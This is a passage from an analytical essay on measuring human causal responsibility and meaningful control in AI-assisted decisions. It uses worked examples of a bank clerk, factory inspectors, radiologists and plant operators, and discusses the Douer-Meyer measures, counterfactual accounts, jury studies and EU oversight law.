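The same reasoning gives an even less helpful answer for the factory inspector. She errs on 309 items in 1,000 when working alone and on 122 with the light. The light caused none of those 122 errors if she would have made them all anyway, and it caused every one if they all fall among the 691 items she would have judged correctly alone. Error rates alone therefore allow any probability from 0 to 100% that the light caused a given error.

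Knowing how she decides narrows this down. If she uses the ideal cutoffs with the light and a cutoff of zero without it, she would have avoided about 63% of her 122 errors had there been no light. Whether a particular error is one of these depends on how tall the item looked to her.

### Two measures for one event

Douer and Meyer measure human responsibility for a single event differently depending on whether the human chose the action. If a machine acts alone, as when a car brakes without the driver's involvement, they put the human's contribution at zero. If the human chose the action, they propose one measure of the information behind the choice and another of the choice itself.

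Their worked example is abstract, but it could describe a bank clerk who reviews payments, 20% of which are fraudulent. Her own d′ is 1.5, and a system with a d′ of 2.0 helps her. A correct decision earns 10 points, blocking a legitimate payment loses 10, and letting a fraudulent one through loses 20. (One line of the paper gives the last payoff as 20 instead of −20, but the later calculations use −20.) The system's threshold suits these odds and payoffs, so it flags 69% of the fraudulent payments and 7% of the legitimate ones.

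The system flags a payment. The clerk's own impression of it has a value of −1.5 on Douer and Meyer's scale, which is measured from the mean of the noise distribution. Measured from the midpoint, as the factory cutoffs are, the value is −2.25. The payment looks more innocent to her than about 93% of legitimate ones. She lets it through, and it turns out to be fraudulent.

| Information used | Probability of fraud |
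|---|---|
| How common fraud is | 20% |
| That and the system's alert | 72% |
| That and the clerk's impression | 1% |
| All of it | 8% |

The first measure compares the bottom row with the two above it. If the final probability is close to the one based on the system alone, the human added little. Douer and Meyer measure closeness with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two yes-or-no probabilities p and q, it can be written with the entropy function h as

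D(p, q) = √( h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2 )

The human's share of the information is then

D(all, system) / (D(all, system) + D(all, human))

The distance from 8% to 72% is 0.58 and from 8% to 1% is 0.16, so the clerk's share is 0.58/0.74, or 79%. She contributes most of the information even though the system is the better detector. The system is about ten times as likely to flag a fraudulent payment as a legitimate one, but a legitimate payment is about 29 times as likely as a fraudulent one to look this innocent to her.

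The second measure asks how reasonable her choice was, given everything she knew. At a probability of 8%, letting the payment through is worth 7.6 points on average and blocking it −8.4. Douer and Meyer did not want a tiny difference in expected value to make one action entirely right and the other entirely wrong. They therefore convert the expected values into probabilities of choosing each action with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action's expected value. The reasonableness of an action is its probability divided by that of the most probable action:

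reasonableness = e^(expected value of the action − expected value of the best action)

Letting the payment through scores 100%, and blocking it scores e^(−16), which is practically zero. The clerk made the right decision but lost 20 points, a loss that would occur in 8% of such cases. Investigators would probably review only those 8%, and in every file they would find that an employee had dismissed a correct warning.

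Neither score depends on what the clerk was thinking. The first measure assumes that she combines the evidence perfectly, so she would have the same 79% if she had let the payment through because she wanted to go home. The second does not penalise her for failing to gather evidence. Someone who barely looks at a payment may act reasonably on the little she knows, though a court might well call the careless look negligent. To cover such cases, one would have to apply the measure to her earlier decision about how carefully to look.

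An investigator would also need to know how the payment looked to the clerk, which banks do not record. If it had looked like an average legitimate payment, with a value of 0 instead of −1.5, the probability of fraud would have been 45%, her share of the information 38%, and the reasonableness of letting the payment through only 7%. A clerk who faces dismissal has a strong incentive to remember the payment as looking more innocent than it did. Douer and Meyer suggest applying their measures to the UBS case, using the warning system's error rates and the employees' ability to detect fraud, but they do not give figures for either.

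### The unit of the payoffs

Douer and Meyer observe that the reasonableness of an action is almost always close to 0 or 1. They do find a near-tie when d′ is 1.35 for the human and 1.5 for the system. The softmax probabilities are then 56% and 44%, so the less attractive action has a reasonableness of 0.44/0.56, or 78%. They attribute the rarity of such cases to the exponential form of the function, but the size of the numbers in the exponent matters just as much.

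If we divide all the clerk's payoffs by ten, the best action stays the same at every probability of fraud, and so does the ideal β, which depends only on the ratio of the payoffs. But the difference in expected value between her two actions falls from 16 points to 1.6, and the reasonableness of blocking the payment rises from almost zero to e^(−1.6), or about 20%. If we divide by 100 instead, it rises to 85%. The verdict on the clerk can therefore depend on whether the bank records the payoffs in dollars or cents.

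Douer and Meyer used the smaller numbers in the factory experiments, where the payoffs were 1, 1, −1 and −2, exactly a tenth of those in this example. On that scale, even an inspector who accepted an item she knew to be defective would score 5%, the lowest score any action could get.

The problem arises because only the relative sizes of the intervals between utilities are meaningful. LessWrong's *utility function* explains that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its choices unchanged. The constant cancels out of the ratio, but the multiplier does not.

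Economists who use the same function to model people's choices multiply the utilities by a scale parameter, μ. The options become equally probable as μ approaches zero, and the best option becomes certain as μ grows. EPFL's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, sets μ to 1 because it cannot be identified separately, but warns that the parameter still exists. Setting μ to 1 is harmless when researchers estimate the utilities from actual choices, because the estimates then include the scale. Douer and Meyer chose their payoffs by hand, so their scale is not based on how people behave.

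One remedy would be to estimate μ from the decisions of competent clerks. The score would then reflect how often such a clerk would choose the same action. This is at least a recognisable standard, though it would excuse careless decisions in a careless profession. It would be simpler to drop the exponential and report two probabilities, neither of which depends on the currency. Blocking a payment is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 40%, and on the clerk's evidence it was 8%.

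Changing the unit does not affect which action scores 100%, so the conclusion that the clerk acted reasonably still holds. That conclusion does depend on whose payoffs go into the formula. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs that the human associates with each outcome, so a clerk who did not care about fraud would score well for ignoring it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Lawyers usually analyze a single event with the "but for" test. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) describes this as determining whether the outcome would have occurred without the exposure. The test is easy to apply to the clerk because the bank would have lost nothing if she had blocked the payment.

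A graded version gives an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other agents' actions, that would make this agent's action decisive. If a committee of three votes unanimously, one other member would have to switch to make any given member's vote decisive, so each member's responsibility is 1/2. After a vote of two to one, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. Douer and Meyer considered this measure in their original paper but chose not to use it, partly because it is deterministic and partly because a designer needs an average over future events rather than a judgement on a known one. The second reason does not apply to a past event.

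*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats people as responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did.

These tests do not distinguish between aided decisions. If the human has the last word and one of two actions is right, the human could have prevented any error by choosing the other action. The warning light never has that power, because the user can always overrule it. Under these tests, the clerk is therefore fully responsible, and so is the chemical plant operator who pressed the stop button after a false alarm.

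A more informative comparison changes the arrangement instead of the final choice. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) do this in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. They work out what would have happened under another arrangement by replacing an equation and keeping the rest of the case fixed. In their main set-up, an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes doubtful cases to a human, and they compare this with a human who decides everything. They define the blameworthiness of using the AI as the resulting increase in the probability of a bad outcome, or zero if there is no increase, and reduce it if the AI lowers the cost of decisions.

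Under one proposed account, responsibility for a specific error depends on whether the human working alone would also have made it. If not, the error counts as avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed its rule for requesting help are responsible. If so, the error counts as inevitable, and the human is responsible if the AI had asked for help. Otherwise, the AI and the designer are responsible.

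Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The combined system made these errors:

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer |
| Inevitable, AI did not ask for help | 83 | The AI and the designer |
| Inevitable, AI asked for help | 2 | The human |

The simulated doctor is thus responsible for two of the 158 errors. The middle row assigns the AI responsibility for 83 errors, more than half of the total, but this does not follow from the counterfactual. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that asking for help would have changed nothing in those cases. They hold the AI responsible anyway because they think an AI should always consider the potential benefit of human help. This is a reasonable judgement about the AI's duties, but it is not a finding about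 what caused the errors.

Using a classifier in place of the doctor also removes the main practical difficulty, which is that a real doctor who has seen the AI's answer can no longer judge the X-ray without knowing it. A researcher can rerun the classifier on the same X-ray and see exactly what it would have done alone.

### One alert dismissed and one obeyed

We can see where these methods differ by applying them all to the clerk and the plant operator. For Qi and colleagues' rule to fit, we have to treat an alert as a request for human review, because both women decide every case themselves.

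| | Clerk who dismissed a correct alert | Operator who obeyed a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Would the other choice have prevented the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility as 1/(N + 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Would the harm have occurred without the system? | Yes | No |
| Responsible under Qi and colleagues' rule | The clerk | The system and its designer |
| Human's share of the information | 79% | 0% |
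| Reasonableness of the action | 100% | 100%, if the alarm is reliable enough to act on |

The operator was a cause of the injury under the "but for" test, but she scores zero on the information measure because she added nothing to the light's information. An inquiry that used only one of the two would miss an important part of what happened that night.

The clerk's 79% is easier to misread, because the 21% left for the system can look like a share of the blame. The alert pointed towards fraud, and the bank might have kept its money if she had given the alert more weight. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far a piece of evidence moved the final probability, but not whether the move was towards the truth. A counterfactual comparison takes this into account. She would have let the payment through even without the alert, but she would have blocked it without her own impression, so only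 her impression changed the outcome.

Counterfactuals work poorly when two pieces of evidence agree. Suppose the system flags a legitimate payment and the clerk's own impression is equally suspicious. Either piece of evidence alone would put the probability of fraud at 72%, and together they put it at 96%, so she blocks the payment. She would still have blocked it without either one, so neither made a difference by itself, although together they caused the error. The information measure assigns the clerk 50% of the responsibility, which is surely a better description. When two causes are both necessary, each made all the difference. Dawid and colleagues accept that the probabilities of separate causes can add up to more than 1, as they may for a smoker with lung cancer who lives beside a busy road.

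The last row of the table matters most for deciding whether to discipline the clerk. Only that row distinguishes her from a clerk who dismissed the same alert with no good reason, because the rows about causes are the same for any clerk who would have let the payment through unaided. Her share of the information would be more useful for deciding whether to improve the system or her training.

### Judging a failed commute

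*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment on how people judge responsibility for a single event. Fifty participants watched animated commutes on a grid of streets, in which a woman called Jane and an AI shared a car and had to reach her workplace in time. Jane knew which roads were closed, the AI knew where traffic was congested, and neither knew about accidents. At some point the AI asked Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decided based on what she knew.

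All 16 commutes failed. The two commutes in each of the eight pairs had the same route, decisions and outcome, and differed only in whether one patch of traffic was congested. This determined whether Jane would have arrived on time if she had made the other choice. After each commute, participants rated Jane's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

Participants rated Jane's responsibility about 6.5 points higher when the other choice would have succeeded. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.78, so the effect may be close to zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it moderate, but it is small given that this fact would be decisive under the "but for" test. Participants also rated Jane as more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew at the time, while the AI's average rating stayed the same.

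Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled Jane's ratings with two quantities: how likely she had been to make the other choice, given her beliefs, and how likely that choice was to have succeeded. The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings for the 16 commutes, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long she drove. The first quantity seems to account for most of the model's accuracy. When they tested each model on ratings that had not been used to fit it, a model with only the first quantity did almost as well as the full model, and the difference was within the margin of error. A model with only the second quantity did worst of the six they compared.

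The first quantity closely resembles Douer and Meyer's reasonableness. It is a softmax of the chance of success Jane would have expected from each choice. Because it uses probabilities instead of points, changing the currency does not affect it, but Tsirtsis and colleagues still had to pick the scale parameter by hand. They set it to 8 and suggest that future experiments could estimate it. On average, the participants seem to have judged Jane mainly by whether her choice made sense and only slightly by whether the alternative would have worked.

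Participants judged the AI differently from Jane. The time the AI spent driving had a correlation of 0.96 with its average ratings, compared with 0.64 for a counterfactual model. Participants also disagreed a lot about Jane, which the averages conceal. Driving time was the best predictor of ratings of Jane for 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model was best for only three.

People may judge a human by a different standard because the partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 participants judged morally serious mistakes where it was unclear which teammate was at fault. They gave the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

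### Mock juries and the missed brain bleed

The closest real counterpart to the clerk is a radiologist who finds nothing on a scan that an AI has correctly flagged. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

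Some of this severity is justified, since even an ideal user needs stronger evidence to dismiss a scan after an alert. But the jurors knew that the AI was right, and the radiologist did not know this. The jurors also could not know how clear the scan had looked. In the clerk's case, how clear the evidence looked made the difference between a reasonableness of 7% and one of 100%. Telling jurors how often the AI errs made them more lenient. This effect was clearest when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, where support for the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

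Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the jurors found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two.

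Douer and Meyer's formulas would give both radiologists the same scores if they ended up with the same evidence. The jurors may have assumed that two readings meant a more careful look, which would be a fair inference, but Penn State's *how ai integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore their reasons. If the radiologist writes down the first reading before seeing the AI's result, the record also preserves the human's own evidence. Both of Douer and Meyer's measures require that evidence, and an inquiry would otherwise have to reconstruct it from memory.

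## Assigned duties and actual influence

A hospital that buys an AI to read scans still asks a radiologist to sign the reports. Her duty stays the same as the AI improves, but her influence on the results may shrink. Governments often respond to worries about automation by assigning such duties. US policy on autonomous weapons, as Douer and Meyer quote it, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy is that weapons will always be under human control.

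Douer and Meyer think such policies can mislead. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome.
2. An ideal user of a system far better than the user has almost none, provided both have the same payoffs.
3. Giving that user the final word therefore does not secure meaningful control.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because "almost none" is more than zero. With the strong system, the weaker factory inspector has an ideal share of 12%, which one could call meaningful. Douer and Meyer need a minimum share below which control stops being meaningful, but they do not propose one.

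Douer and Meyer's argument is strongest when the human's share of responsibility is exactly zero. They borrow an example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator sits alone in a room and authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light goes on. Like the chemical plant operator with the stop button, this person makes the final decision every time but has no information on which to base it, so hardly anyone would say that they control the weapon.

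However, most supervisors do know something, and for them the second premise depends on what "far better" means. Douer and Meyer expect that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, but this forecast is about average performance. A machine could do better than its operator across thousands of targets and still fail to recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, which the operator might see at once. Comparing a single d′ for each would not show this difference.

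### Rare interventions

The first premise looks doubtful if "causal responsibility" means the entropy ratio. Suppose a computer controls a valve in a chemical plant and asks an operator to approve each of its 100,000 recommendations a year. Half are to open the valve and half are to keep it closed. She follows all but one, which would have released toxic gas over the nearby town. She refuses it because she can smell a leak that no sensor detects.

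Her measured responsibility for the year is about 0.02%. For a colleague who overrules one recommendation in ten at random, measured responsibility is 47%, and that colleague would have opened the valve nine times out of ten.

An averted disaster counts the same in the ratio as a pointless disagreement. Stakes affect the theoretical share only by changing where an ideal user sets the cutoffs. To measure how much the first operator helps, the plant would have to compare its expected losses with and without her.

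She might also find nothing to refuse for a whole year. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, say that a supervisor who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone makes no causal difference to the output, but would have prevented a defective one. They regard this watchfulness as a large part of effective oversight. If they are right, a person can have control over a process during a year in which her share is zero.

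Douer and Meyer could reply that the power to intervene is useless to someone who cannot tell when to use it. We can test this by measuring the share of the system's errors that the human would catch. With the strong factory system, the ideal weaker inspector catches about 7% of them, while the ideal skilled inspector catches about 62%. By this measure, the weaker inspector still has little meaningful control, but the operator who can smell the leak does have it, because her information covers exactly the errors that the computer cannot detect.

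Douer and Meyer themselves recommend something close to this. They say people have a significant share of the responsibility only when they add something to the machine's abilities, for instance through independent sources of information. The disagreement is about how much weight to give a contribution that is rarely needed.

In practice, it is hard to know whether a supervisor could make such a contribution. A log with no overrides looks the same whether she was alert or asleep all year. The plant could mix simulated faults in with the real recommendations and count how many she stops, but this test would not cover faults that nobody had thought to simulate.

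Douer and Meyer expect that engineers and regulators will have to choose between fully autonomous systems and limits on automation. They warn that as machines improve, keeping people involved may serve only to satisfy a rule. A regulator who worries mainly about rare disasters could accept some needless interference from these people in order to have someone there. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the person would notice the disaster, which the entropy ratio does not measure.

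### Choosing the threshold and the occasion

People can also influence decisions before the system makes any. Suppose a factory manager sets the threshold of the strong system and an inspector then follows the light without looking at the items. If the manager changes β from 1 to 0.03, the factory rejects 79% of its items instead of 42.5%, and the proportion of defective items that reach customers falls from one in eight to one in 250. The formula gives the inspector a share of zero at both settings. The manager's choice changes many decisions, but the formula assigns all of that influence to the machine because it passes through the light.

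Baum and Laux call this kind of influence "anticipatory". Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency before the driver could react. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, but may be able to adjust its sensitivity or the distance at which it starts. They count this as supervision only if someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise the setting afterwards; otherwise, the setting is part of the design. They expect this form of control to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to review each step.

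Deciding whether to use a system is another opportunity for control. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the system scans areas someone has designated, and their calculation begins once it detects an object there. A commander who keeps the weapon away from a town may prevent more civilian deaths than an operator who reviews every target, but the operator's calculated share of responsibility does not reflect the commander's decision.

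This only partly answers the argument about control. Humans can control a system whose operator contributes nothing, but those humans are often managers, commanders or designers. Someone else's choice of threshold gives no control to an operator who cannot change it. Even people who can change the threshold may do so poorly, like the students who moved theirs too little.

### Approval and veto

Engineers often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each action, from a human "on the loop", who can only stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Douer and Meyer calculate the same share of responsibility for both. In their weapon example, the operator sees the same classification and the same independent evidence under either arrangement, and an ideal operator makes the same choice. Only the physical response differs, because an operator in the loop must act to fire and one on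 the loop must act to prevent firing. They conclude that the difference is not always as great as people think, but note that their calculation ignores time.

Baum and Laux hold that the two causal roles differ in kind. They call an approval requirement a "gate" because the system produces no output without the human's contribution. They call a veto a "switch" because the system produces outputs by default and the human can only redirect it. They point out that a well-known scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, presents the move from approval at level 5 to a time-limited veto at level 6 as just one more step in the machine's authority.

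Both claims can be true because they answer different questions. Douer and Meyer ask how an attentive person's choices relate to the machine's output, while Baum and Laux ask what would happen if the person contributed nothing. The answer to the second question matters once the operator is a real person rather than an ideal one.

Suppose an inspector follows every indication of the strong factory system when she is paying attention, but is distracted during one red light in ten. If the machine needs her approval to reject an item, it keeps the item whenever she is distracted. If she has only a veto, it throws the item away. Her measured share is 21% under the approval rule and zero under the veto rule, although she has the same lapses in both. (The 21% consists entirely of inattention, so it hardly speaks for the approval rule.)

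If nobody responds, a weapon that waits for approval may miss its target, while one that fires by default takes a shot that nobody considered. In a chemical plant, a stop mechanism that waits for approval might be more dangerous than one that acts without it. A designer therefore has to decide which default is safer when nobody responds, and a share of responsibility calculated for an ideal user doesn't help with that decision.

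A person's influence also depends on how much time they have. Someone with half a second to veto an action may be unable to do so in practice. If the system needs approval, it has to wait, but a person who must approve hundreds of actions an hour may stop reading them. Baum and Laux accept that someone who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything.

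### The double bind

An operator may be afraid to overrule a machine even with the authority and good evidence to do so. In *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985, Woods imagined an expert system that recommends solutions to a user who has to gather its data, filter out its mistakes and answer for the outcome. The user can in principle overrule the system, but Woods warned that the user might either reject everything it proposes, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call it unreliable, or never overrule it because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious. He called this a responsibility/authority double bind.

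The bank clerk from the previous section shows how liability can take away authority. She was right to let the flagged payment through, because her evidence put the probability of fraud at only 8%. If the bank now announces that anyone who dismisses a correct alert will lose 300 points instead of 20, she should block any flagged payment with a probability of fraud above about 6%, including this one. The bank still lets her make the final decision, but the larger penalty makes it unwise for her to dismiss the alert.

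Woods contrasts this with referring a problem to a human specialist, where a person usually hands over both authority and responsibility. With a machine, authority may in practice shift to the machine while the person remains responsible.

Douer and Meyer use "double bind" mainly for operators who lack the authority to carry out their duties. They add that operators with full authority can also have little influence on the outcome. A driver in thick fog, for example, may depend almost entirely on her car's sensors, so that her own decisions add little. More freedom to overrule alerts would help the clerk but not the driver, who needs better information.

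Woods's remedy was to treat the machine's output as evidence for the user to weigh instead of a solution to accept or reject. Ideal users do this when they follow the two-cutoff rule. But users need enough expertise to weigh evidence well, and Woods asked how they would keep that expertise if the machine did most of the work.

### Moral crumple zones

When an operator's assigned duties exceed their actual influence, an accident may leave the person nearest the machine with most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what it did.

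One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

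Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation when managers had known about the blockages for weeks, workers had been told to cut corners in testing valves, and designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

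Unlike a human with hardly any causal share, these operators changed the outcome by overriding the automatic safety system. The system responded to their commands, but their control was limited because they were misinformed. People can therefore have a large causal share in an outcome and deserve little blame for it. An inquiry would have to ask how reasonable it was to stop the pumps given what the instruments showed.

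A small share does not excuse anyone either. Elish begins with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat at the wheel. If a safety driver read a novel throughout the journey, the car would make every decision, and her measured share would be zero because she neglected her duty. A driver who watched the road but had no time to react could also have a share of zero.

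The two drivers differ in what an attentive person could have done in their place. If an ideal user would have seen the pedestrian in time and braked, the low share of the driver who was reading counts against her. If even an ideal user could have done nothing, the company assigned a duty that nobody could perform, and the driver was there mainly to take the blame. Operators of such systems may sense this. Faas and colleagues found that drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one action to choose from, and warn that restricted overseers can end up as scapegoats.

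### Two European laws

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Douer and Meyer expect organisations to comply by adding a person to the process. That person will rely largely on the system's information, so their share in the decision will probably be minimal, even though the decision is no longer formally automated.

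Courts can look past the formal arrangement to some extent. Baum and Laux mention the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The ruling concerned scores on which lenders draw heavily. The entropy ratio alone cannot establish such reliance, because a lender who always follows the score and one who always independently agrees with it both have a share of zero. A court would also need to know what the lender would have decided without the score.

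The EU's AI Act sets a different standard. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Baum and Laux interpret this as requiring someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, and argue that such oversight may protect people better than merely having a human involved in the decision. They also define an overseer as someone whose contribution the system does not need to operate normally.

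That definition fits some of the Act awkwardly, because Article 14, which covers oversight, also includes an approval requirement. As adopted in 2024, it requires two people, with some exceptions, to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux can answer that they allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that someone whose approval keeps a process running may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest adding independent reviewers who look for patterns across many decisions, and designing systems to reveal disagreements with the human.

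The oversight duty does not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The same rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the oversight duty in Article 14.

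Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the deadlines were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready, so companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. Oversight will be especially hard to standardise. A company could report how many planted errors its overseers catch, how quickly they can stop the system and what it does if they fail to respond. But Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so someone will still have to decide how many missed errors the law should tolerate.
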